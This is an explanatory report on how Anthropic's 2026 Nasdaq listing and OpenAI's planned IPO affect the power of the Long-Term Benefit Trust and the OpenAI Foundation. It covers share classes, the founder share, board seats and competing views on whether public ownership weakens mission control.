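# How Stock Market Listings Test Foundation and Trust Control of OpenAI and Anthropic

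## The two companies, their control bodies and how far each listing has gone

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are artificial intelligence companies based in San Francisco. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Each is a for-profit company with a separate body above it that chooses directors to hold the business to a stated mission. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Both arrangements date from when the companies were private and could choose their investors.

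Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November 2026. OpenAI has filed for a listing, which it expects in 2027. There are therefore only a few weeks of evidence about Anthropic's Trust under public ownership, and only a plan to examine for OpenAI's Foundation.

### What an initial public offering changes

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on a stock exchange. To go public in the United States, a company must file a registration statement on Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator. The statement describes the company's finances, its risks and the rights its shares carry. The company may submit drafts confidentially, but it must publish the document at least 15 days before its managers start pitching the shares to investors. Banks acting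 as underwriters then collect orders, agree on a price with the company and sell the shares.

The new owners differ from a start-up's backers. Some choose the stock, but many others end up owning it without deciding to, through index funds, which buy the shares on a published list such as the S&P 500. The firm that draws up the list, the index provider, in effect decides what these funds buy. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, reported experts' expectation that index funds could soon put Anthropic's shares into Americans' 401(k) accounts, the standard workplace retirement plans. The fund manager, rather than the saver, usually votes on such shares. Because managers with stakes in thousands of companies cannot study every ballot, many pay a proxy adviser, a firm that recommends how to vote at shareholder meetings. ISS and Glass Lewis are the largest.

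A listed company also has to publish far more, including audited accounts every year, quarterly reports, prompt notice of major events and a statement to shareholders before each annual meeting. Anthropic's case shows how much this can add to the public record. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 7 October, loops (2026) worked out from the company's charter who elected each director, but noted that the agreement governing the Trust was not public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed nineteen days later and described every class of share on its cover. Securities law makes a company liable for material misstatements in such a document, so it carries more weight than a blog post on a corporate website.

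A private company gets a new valuation when it raises money, perhaps once or twice a year. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion after a funding round in May 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Once trading began, investors revised that figure by the minute. The company sold its shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The next day they closed at $88.91.

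### Votes, money and purpose

A company's charter sets the rights attached to its shares. Delaware law, which governs both companies, lets a charter create several classes of share with full, limited or no voting power, and give one class the right to elect particular directors. The law does not require a shareholder's voting power to be proportional to its claim on profits.

Anthropic's shareholdings show how far ownership can be separated from control. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter reading of the final prospectus, puts Amazon's holding at 14.6% of the company's stock and Google's at 13.4%, before slight dilution from the underwriters' extra shares. Both investors hold a class of stock with no vote on general matters. The Trust's stock pays nothing but elects four of the seven directors. Investors accept such terms when they want returns more than control and the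 company has enough bidders to insist.

A few terms recur in disputes over companies with this kind of structure.

| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Director-electing share | Special stock that carries the right to choose directors whatever its economic value: Class T at Anthropic, Class N at OpenAI |
| Class N | A label with two unrelated meanings: nonvoting stock at Anthropic, the Foundation's director-electing stock at OpenAI |
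| Founder share | Anthropic's single Class F share, which the co-founders' company holds and which carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote |
| Controlled company | A listed company in which one person, group or company holds over half the voting power for electing directors, which excuses it from some board rules |
| Sunset | A term that ends special voting rights after a set time or event |
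| Free float | The shares that outside investors can freely trade |
| Entrenchment | A position in which other shareholders cannot remove those in control |

OpenAI and Anthropic are also both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form that Delaware introduced in 2013. A PBC is a for-profit company that sells shares and can pay dividends, but its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run.

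The law does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest. A board that cares mostly about returns and one that gives up a good deal of revenue for safety could both claim to comply, and at an ordinary PBC the shareholders decide which kind they get. The PBC form alone is therefore fairly weak protection for a mission. PBCs have listed before, starting with Laureate Education in 2017. Anthropic and OpenAI are unusual in the body that picks their directors.

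### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023. The Trust's power comes from Class T stock, which only it holds. Anthropic created the stock by amending its charter at the close of its Series C funding round. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by lawyers who had advised the company, described a group of experts in AI and ethics who would gain the power to elect a majority of the board "over time". That power grew in steps that depended on dates and on the amount of money raised. Since the last step took effect in February 2026, the Trust has had the right to four of the seven seats.

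Filling the seats took longer. The Trust's early choices included Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent. When Vas Narasimhan of the drugmaker Novartis joined the board, Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors had become a majority. By early October, however, loops counted only three directors from the Trust (Hastings, Narasimhan and the former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell) and one empty seat, so the Trust's choices made up half of the six people on the board.

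The Trust has five seats. Its chair is Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. The fifth seat became vacant in August and was still empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notice to a committee of the company's board. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

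When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment, it stressed that trustees hold no equity and are independent of its managers and investors. These conditions do not stop a trustee from later joining the company. The August vacancy arose because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice and a trustee since January, left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

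Anthropic's trustees elect and can remove directors, and Kahn reported that they also advise the company's leadership on major decisions, particularly those about AI's risks. The executives run the business, including its products, budgets and model releases, and answer to the board.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. A reorganisation in October 2025 turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints the Group's directors and makes philanthropic grants. It owned about 26% of the Group when the reorganisation closed, so unlike Anthropic's trustees, it would gain financially from a higher share price.

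The two bodies also differ in their membership. At the reorganisation the Foundation's board consisted of Bret Taylor as chair, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Lawrence Summers, who resigned the next month. All of them except Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, also sat on the board of the Group. The Foundation, like the Trust, chooses directors and leaves the running of the business to others, but in late 2025 most of the Foundation's directors had chosen themselves for the Group's board. They included Altman, whereas no Anthropic executive is a trustee.

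### Anthropic's listing

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC. It said this gave it the option to go public, but did not state the offering's size, price or date. Anthropic filed the S-1 publicly on 26 October, with the number of shares and the price range still blank.

The SEC cleared the registration on 18 November, and that evening Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 for 980 million Class A shares, the ordinary voting stock. The company sold about 956 million of them and existing holders sold the other 24 million. The price was above the marketed range and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion. SpaceX had set the previous record of $75 billion in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record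 IPO*). Trading began the next morning under the symbol ANT.

Larger totals also circulate because the underwriters used their full option on another 147 million shares, and at the same time seven companies bought nonvoting stock in a private sale at the same price. Anthropic (2026) published the final count on 20 November.

| Part of the sale | Shares | Gross proceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public offering as priced on 18 November | 980.0 million Class A (voting) | $81.3 billion |
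| Underwriters' option | 147.0 million Class A (voting) | $12.2 billion |
| Private sale | 313.3 million Class N (nonvoting) | $26.0 billion |
| Total | 1,440.3 million | $119.5 billion |

About $2 billion of the total went to the existing holders who sold. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees and expenses, according to Zinner. About $12.5 billion of that is not new money, because Google's purchase of about $10 billion and the chipmaker AMD's of $2.5 billion count against financing the two had already conditionally promised. Anthropic received that money sooner and gave up the same amount of later financing. The other private buyers were Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and TSMC Partners. Most of the seven sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

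More than a fifth of the money came from buyers who received no general voting rights in return. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the $93.5 billion of Class A stock in the public offering is roughly 6% of the company. The founders, staff and earlier investors still own nearly all the rest.

### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026, a week after Anthropic, that it had filed confidentially for an IPO. Its executives have since pushed the date back. On 19 August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner, according to *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (PYMNTS, 2026). *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported that a listing before 2027 depended on growth holding up. In mid-September Altman ruled out 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public", according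 to *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). At a Wall Street Journal conference on 4 November, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said only that OpenAI expects to be ready for an offering in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026).

The narrower date of the first half of 2027 has less support. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gave it on 1 December without naming a source. The article presents this as a delay from 2026, though Altman had already given up on a 2026 listing in September. It also reports that OpenAI had wanted $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion but, after weaker demand than it expected, now seeks up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. A day later, Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion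 and postpones IPO* (2026) put the amount raised so far at about $11 billion.

Three senior executives have named 2027 as the year for a listing, but the more specific timing, to a half of that year, comes from secondary press reports. OpenAI has not published an S-1, so outsiders cannot yet see which shares it would offer the public or what voting rights they would carry. SEC rules let it keep those terms private until about two weeks before it starts marketing the stock.

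## Four views of what a listing does to mission control

Lawyers, investors and writers on AI were arguing over what a listing does to mission control before Anthropic's shares began trading, and they now hold four broad positions. Most of the detail concerns Anthropic because its share terms are public. Some people hold parts of more than one position, and people who read Anthropic's charter the same way can still disagree about whether to welcome it.

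### A listing fixes mission control in place

Anthropic argues that its share classes protect its mission from people who buy its stock for other reasons. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, written by two Reuters journalists, quotes the company's S-1 as calling its seven co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Trust elects most of the board, and the founder share decides almost every other vote. Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* explains that issuing new stock cannot dilute the founder share.

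Lichtenberg quoted Anthropic's warning to buyers that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders. Companies often overstate risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, but the vote shares support this warning, since Class A's 49.9% cannot outvote the founders' 50.1%.

A listing matters because it changes bargaining. A private company negotiates each funding round with a few large investors, any of whom can ask for a charter change as a condition of investing. Someone who buys on Nasdaq usually pays another shareholder, so they have nothing to offer the company and can only accept the terms or stay away. The Trust's designers also wanted the arrangement to become harder to change over time. Morley and colleagues wrote that the supermajority of stockholders needed to change it grows because the need for commitment increases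 as the technology becomes more powerful.

Under the plan, the Trust's Class T share has no expiry date, but the founder share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. After that, the board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL. Companies once favoured staggered terms as a defence against hostile takeovers, because a bidder cannot replace the whole board in one election.

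Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, read the OpenAI Foundation's position in much the same way. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) points out that the Foundation's control comes from its Class N stock, so it could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. Aguilar and Bracy consider this a danger to investors, because the company's controller must put a charitable mission ahead of the share price. They were urging the SEC to pause the listing or attach conditions to it, which gave them reason to emphasise the risks, but their argument depends on the Foundation's control lasting.

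Fixed voting rights are reassuring only if the people in control keep supporting the mission, since those rights determine who decides but not what they decide. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The terms must also stay the same. But Anthropic wrote that it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and KSL reported that the company has planned for its Class T stock disappearing or passing to someone with no tie to its mission.

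The claim would be weaker if an amendment cut the Trust's powers after investors pressed for it, or if the controllers of similar companies had a record of giving up their special rights soon after listing.

### A listing weakens control that stays intact on paper

Other critics accept that the new shareholders cannot outvote anyone, but doubt that this settles the matter, because controllers can keep every legal right and become reluctant to use it. Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School who researches stakeholder governance and unequal voting rights, said in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that if staff make decisions for safety reasons that hurt profits, the stock price will react, and investors will then have reasons to press the company. Earlier in November he had talked with Frazier on the legal site Lawfare's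 podcast about what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit (Frazier, 2026, *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*).

The same pressure reaches staff through their own savings. NPR put the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though the distribution is surely very uneven. Each co-founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still rises and falls with the share price. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told NPR that the money would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". Great wealth could also weaken this pressure, since people who have more than they can spend may care less about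 a fall in the share price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

Anthropic will probably need to raise more outside money too. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) carried a New York Times forecast that the company would spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burned billions of dollars. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found a healthier position in the filing, with positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and $131 billion on hand before the offering. He also counted roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power and expected more to follow. On those figures Anthropic does not urgently need cash, but its commitments give it good reason to keep investors friendly.

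*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported an acrimonious split between the newly public company and the AI safety movement that helped create it. This matters for control because trustees rely on more than their voting rights. In a dispute, they would want staff and outside supporters who cared enough about safety to back them, and they would have fewer such allies if these people fell out with the company or left it.

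Investor pressure could change trustees' behaviour before anyone cast a vote. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, studies companies that let mission guardians override investors, and wrote a paper on them with the doctoral candidate Idan Reiter. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, interviewed him on the day Anthropic filed its confidential draft. Fried expected that if investors strongly disliked a plan, "the guardians will back off", because stockholders can end the Trust. He regards this as a healthy restraint, though someone who wants the Trust to stand firm when investors object would call it a weakness.

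Fried said that if the Foundation's powers made it hard for OpenAI to list at a reasonable valuation, the company might ask the state attorneys general to modify the agreement behind its 2025 reorganisation. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, pointed to the many people who sit on both of OpenAI's boards and told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made some effort to limit this overlap. Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, stayed off the Group's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the Group's board meetings without a vote.

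Formal control has already failed once at OpenAI. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed Altman, nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. A later independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, had prompted the dismissal. The episode is strong evidence that staff and investors can defeat a board with full legal authority. But OpenAI was a private company, so the episode doesn't show what effect a listing adds.

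Rohan Sharma, a specialist in AI standards, proposed a test for directors in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026), which is to ask who at an AI company can insist on a delay that makes it miss a revenue target. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for its safety policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about a model. The board and the Trust must both approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that the model adds relatively little to the risks rival systems already pose. In other cases, the trustees' influence comes mainly through the directors they elect. Sharma wants boards to estimate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving any launch, so that they learn early whether they could afford one. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, also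 wants firmer arrangements, and argued in *Berkeley Law professor* (2026) that the company's mission "needs machinery".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered such doubts on the first day of trading. He promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that models are safe and said, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure."

His critics assume that public shareholders add to the pressure that private backers, staff and rivals already exert. If the company kept to a long and costly delay while its shares fell, that would be good evidence against them. Evidence in their favour would be harder to find, because a company that cuts its testing by two weeks need not announce it, and outsiders could easily miss the kind of retreat these critics fear.

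### A listing moves control to the founders

One of Mowshowitz's main conclusions from the S-1 was that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through the founder share and, together with the employees, can overrule the Trust. He was describing a shift of power inside the company in which public investors have no part.

The timing supports him. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported, citing two people familiar with the plan, that Anthropic's leaders had never held extra votes and that the new stock would help insulate them from outside shareholders. Anthropic then scheduled the founder share to be issued immediately before the offering closed. Anthropic could have given protection against public investors to the Trust alone, for instance through a right to elect more of the board, but it gave that protection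 to a company owned by its co-founders, who include the chief executive and the president.

Tallarita told NPR that if the trustees wanted to hold back an advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". Most of those employees would own stock whose price might depend on the release. Trustees who expected such an alliance might not try to delay the release, so the power to override them could affect their decisions even if nobody ever used it.

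The founders have other kinds of influence. As a controlled company, Anthropic is exempt from Nasdaq's requirement for a fully independent nominating committee, and KSL reported that it is using the exemption to seat its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could either help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence.

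The arrangement is legally temporary. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, though he thinks it still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. If he is right, control would return to trustees who had spent years in a secondary role.

OpenAI may or may not create anything similar. Gioino reported that Altman chose the Foundation's current board, so he would have less need for a special share than Anthropic's founders.

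This reading depends on the seven founders staying united. Lichtenberg noted that if most of them cannot agree on a vote, the founder share follows the split among Class A holders, and the public's votes would then count. The reading also depends on employees siding with the founders against trustees who might be defending the values that drew some of those employees to the company. The shift is worrying only to someone who expects the founders' judgement to diverge from the mission, and Anthropic describes the founder share as protecting the mission.

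Mowshowitz's account would look much weaker if the Trust openly won a dispute with the founders, for example by electing or keeping a director they opposed. It would also look weaker if founders and staff could not gather enough votes for an override.

### Control that shareholders cannot end is itself the fault

Many institutional investors object to entrenchment, no matter who benefits from it. The fullest recent statement of this view is the Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter sent to SpaceX on 9 June. The council represents pension funds, endowments and foundations with about $5.2 trillion in assets. Its first policy, adopted in 1985, was "one share, one vote". The council reasoned that people who supply a company's capital should have votes in proportion to their stake, so that the board answers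 to all of them.

The council acknowledged that founder-led companies can create substantial value, but objected that public investors in SpaceX would have almost no way to hold managers to account if things went badly. If a company insists on unequal voting rights, the council wants them to end within seven years of the offering unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them. It also criticised a class of SpaceX stock that elects 51% of the directors for as long as a single share of it remains outstanding.

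Several of these points fit Anthropic closely, though the letter was not about it. The Trust's share elects 57% of the directors and has no sunset. The founder share ends when founders leave rather than after a set number of years. The council also wants every member of a nominating committee to be independent, and Anthropic's president sits on its nominating committee. The gap between voting power and financial stake is also wider at Anthropic than at SpaceX. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) puts Elon Musk's claim on SpaceX's cash flows at about 42%, against more than 80% of the votes. Musk loses a great deal if SpaceX does badly, whereas Anthropic's trustees elect a majority of its board and have no claim on its profits. Anthropic presents that lack of a stake as the source of their independence. Supporters of one share, one vote would object that the trustees lose nothing if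 they choose directors badly.

Open MIC, a nonprofit that works with shareholders of technology companies, applied this view to the AI companies in its *Investor Brief* (2026), published in May. The *Investor Brief* named OpenAI and Anthropic as the next large offerings and argued that AI matters too much for a few unaccountable "founder kings" to govern it. Its evidence came from social media companies, where it blamed founders' immunity from investors for real-world harm and poor financial results.

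Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller and chief financial officer, asked Anthropic to pause its offering until it had dealt with concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. He repeated the warning in early November, this time emphasizing weaker shareholder rights, according to Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026). The SOC Investment Group, which campaigns for union-linked pension funds, also urged caution about the offering.

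Another complaint was secrecy. Four days before the S-1 appeared, Theo Francis of the Wall Street Journal described a Trust that had great influence over Anthropic and whose rules were undisclosed. The Swiss magazine Bilanz published his article in translation as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Anthropic addressed much of this complaint by attaching the Trust agreement to its filing, which lets investors read the terms but gives them no power to change them.

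Fried and Reiter warn of a problem with mission guardians that they call the "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream maker whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, to protect a social mission. In 2021 those directors made a decision about sales in Israel that set off boycotts and lawsuits, and Unilever eventually imposed the opposite outcome. Fried argues that guardians whom nobody could easily remove harmed both investors and their own cause. He preferred Anthropic's design because investors could end it. But he said so in June, almost five months before Anthropic published the terms of the founder share, which affects whose votes count.

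The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* treated the same supermajority clause as a defect. It raised the concern that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might easily assemble the votes needed to change the Trust. The clause that Fried saw as keeping guardians reasonable might therefore leave the mission exposed to the investors it was supposed to withstand.

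Supporters of equal voting assume that shareholders with real votes would use them well, which for Open MIC includes restraining harm to people who own no shares. Tallarita's argument about the share price suggests the opposite, since he expects investors to press against costly safety decisions. Levine's two requests therefore conflict somewhat, because stronger shareholder rights could go to investors who want faster development. Evidence that investors in listed companies have used their votes to weaken safety or public-interest commitments would damage the case for equal voting, as would good long-run results at companies with entrenched control. Jay Ritter of the University of Florida has found that technology companies listing with unequal votes outperformed comparable stocks over their first three years, though the council's claim concerns damage over a longer period.

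### Where the views part

Five disputed questions separate these positions:

- Can anyone remove the mission body or take away its powers, and whose votes would that require?
- Do stock exchanges, index providers or proxy advisers place any real limit on it?
- Can shareholders, or anyone else, use the courts to hold it or the board to the stated mission?
- Does market pressure change what controllers do when public shareholders cannot outvote them?
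- How have other listed companies under the control of foundations, trusts or founders fared?

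## Who can outvote Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic's founders have no vote on the four board seats that belong to the Trust. Their power over those seats is indirect and depends on the company's employees. When Anthropic filed to go public, Wise (2026) wrote in *Anthropic IPO Live* that nobody would be able to outvote Dario Amodei and six other people, but that is accurate only for questions on which all shareholders vote.

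### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them. Three of the classes pay nothing and exist only to carry votes. The terms in the table come from the cover of Anthropic's S-1, Lichtenberg's account of each class, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights | How it ends |
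| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders, staff and earlier investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full | No end date, and it does not convert |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None | No end date on the S-1's cover |
| F | The founders' company (a single share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None | Lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in the company for 90 days; the founders may also end it ten years after the IPO |
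| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board, with no general vote | None | No end date, but 85% of shareholders can end the Trust, or it can withdraw with the board's approval |

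The general vote covers matters that Anthropic's shareholders vote on together, such as mergers, most charter changes, shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose.

### How the founders got their share

The Information first reported the founders' extra votes in August. On 17 September Anthropic amended its charter to combine the Trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one, without changing the trustees' powers. The amendment did not create the founder share. Eight days later Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported how much of the vote the founders would hold, and that employees would receive a special class of stock to break ties on some corporate issues. The S-1 confirmed both plans in October.

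Under Delaware law, a charter change of this kind needs board approval and then a majority of the outstanding votes. Any class whose rights the change would harm also votes separately. Anthropic needed those votes while it was still private, so they could come from founders, staff and venture investors. People who bought the stock on Nasdaq never voted on the founder share. The Trust probably had no separate vote on it either, because the founder share took general votes, which Class T had never carried.

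When the board gave its approval, two of its six directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei, who would belong to the company holding the share. Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital represented the investors, and the Trust had chosen the other three. A motion with three votes out of six fails. The chief executive could normally break a tie, but by loops' reading of the charter he could not do so when he had a conflict of interest. So if all six directors took part, at least one director chosen by the Trust must have voted to give the founders their majority.

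### The arithmetic of 50.1%

The founders' company has seven members: the two Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Anthropic has often called an eighth person, Ben Mann, a co-founder, but he has no say over the founder share (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). Mann has worked at Anthropic since its founding in January 2021 and co-leads its experimental Labs team. The prospectus leaves him out whenever it refers to co-founders, so he presumably receives Class E stock like any other employee.

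At most founder-controlled companies, insiders hold stock with a fixed number of votes, often ten per share. Their control shrinks when they sell or when the company issues more ordinary stock. Anthropic's Class F share instead carries however many votes make up 50.1% of the total, a design similar to one that the founders of the software company Palantir use. If A is the number of Class A shares, the Class F share has A × 0.501 ÷ 0.499 votes, or about 1.004 for each Class A share.

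According to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), Anthropic sold 956.35 million new Class A shares in the offering at pricing. Each share gave its buyer one vote, and together they raised the founder share's vote count by about 960 million.

An investor who owns 1% of Class A therefore has 1% of 49.9%, or 0.499% of the general vote. That stake cost about $10 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. A valuation of $1.5 trillion at that price implies about 18 billion shares, of which roughly 12 billion are Class A after subtracting the nonvoting stock of Amazon, Google, the Public Benefit Fund and the buyers in the private sale. If Anthropic later issued enough stock to enlarge Class A by a tenth, the investor's share of the general vote would fall to about 0.454%, while the founders would still have 50.1%. Sales by Amazon or Google to outsiders have the same effect on a smaller scale, because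 the nonvoting shares become Class A and dilute everyone except the founders' company.

The founders can also sell shares without losing control. Financer identifies the seven as the sellers of the 23.65 million existing shares in the offering. If they sold equal amounts, each would sell about $280 million worth. Each still owns around 240 million Class A shares, and Lichtenberg calculated that a co-founder could give away 98% of these and keep a say over the controlling vote. The remaining 2% would be worth about $400 million at the offer price.

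For now, the founders' ordinary shares also add to their votes. On the rough count used here, seven holdings of that size make up about 14% of Class A, which brings the founders' total to about 57% of the general vote if they all vote the same way.

Four of the seven founders must agree to direct the founder share's votes; otherwise, those votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Departures would leave this power with fewer founders before ending it. If the rule counts only the founders who remain, two could direct 50.1% of the votes once three are left.

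The share would lapse only if five of the seven founders left. Dina also reported that the founders can name successors in a confidential ranked list. Lichtenberg's description of the lapse rule counts only the original seven, but if a successor could count in place of one of them, founder control might last far longer than the founders' own careers. From November 2036 the founders may also give up the share, but this is weaker than a sunset because it depends on their choosing to surrender their own power.

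### Four seats and three directors

The S-1's cover describes the Trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. An empty seat still counts as authorized, which is why some reports gave the Trust four directors and others three. Jay Kreps gave up the Trust's fourth seat in May, and it was still vacant in late October, according to 凤凰网's list of directors. The trustees could have filled it themselves, and loops urged them to.

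The tie rule makes the empty seat matter more. Under the pre-listing charter, if the three directors from each side deadlocked, Dario Amodei could decide the matter unless he had a conflict of interest. For example, he could have prevailed on a budget or a contract for computing power against every director the Trust had chosen.

It is unclear whether this casting vote survived the listing. Delaware allows a company to give one director extra voting power only through its charter, and loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again just before the offering closed. If the casting vote has gone, a tied motion fails. Amodei would then need support from the Trust's side for anything contested that required the board's approval, while directors who wanted to stop something already under way would need a vote from his side. Ties would therefore tend to favour the executives, because they usually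 write the existing plan.

The listing also changed who fills the other three seats. Common shareholders used to elect two directors, the Amodeis, while investors holding preferred stock elected Razavi. The general vote, which the founders control, now decides all three seats, so venture investors have lost the only seat they had a right to fill.

Investors had already lost some power. An earlier version of the charter required approval from either 61% of the directors or the investors' director for certain matters listed in a private agreement. Since 61% of seven directors is more than four, the Trust's four directors could not have decided those matters alone. That condition was gone by the time loops read the charter. Counting only board seats, the founders gained mainly at the expense of investors, and the Trust kept the seats it had.

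The trustees can replace a director such as Reed Hastings, but they cannot tell him how to vote. Directors owe duties to the company and its public benefit. The directors chosen by the Trust hold the board's main safety positions. Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell make up its safety and risk committee, according to KSL, and Hastings is the lead independent director.

Before the S-1 appeared, Theo Francis's article in Bilanz described a Trust that could also block important company decisions. The charter that loops read instead gave the trustees a right to advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. Notice gives trustees time to act through their directors, but not the power to block the action. Anthropic's safety policy does require the Trust to approve some risk decisions, though the company can revise a policy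 more easily than its charter.

loops also found signs that the Trust had signed a voting agreement, then private, which might have limited its choice of directors. Companies usually end agreements of this kind when they list. If Anthropic kept this one, the trustees may have less freedom over their four seats than Class T suggests.

### The employees' ballot

凤凰网 reported that one of the Trust's four seats is for a "designated" director. When the trustees choose that director, or remove the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to an employee vote. Employees appear to vote through Class E stock, which carries voting rights on only a few matters.

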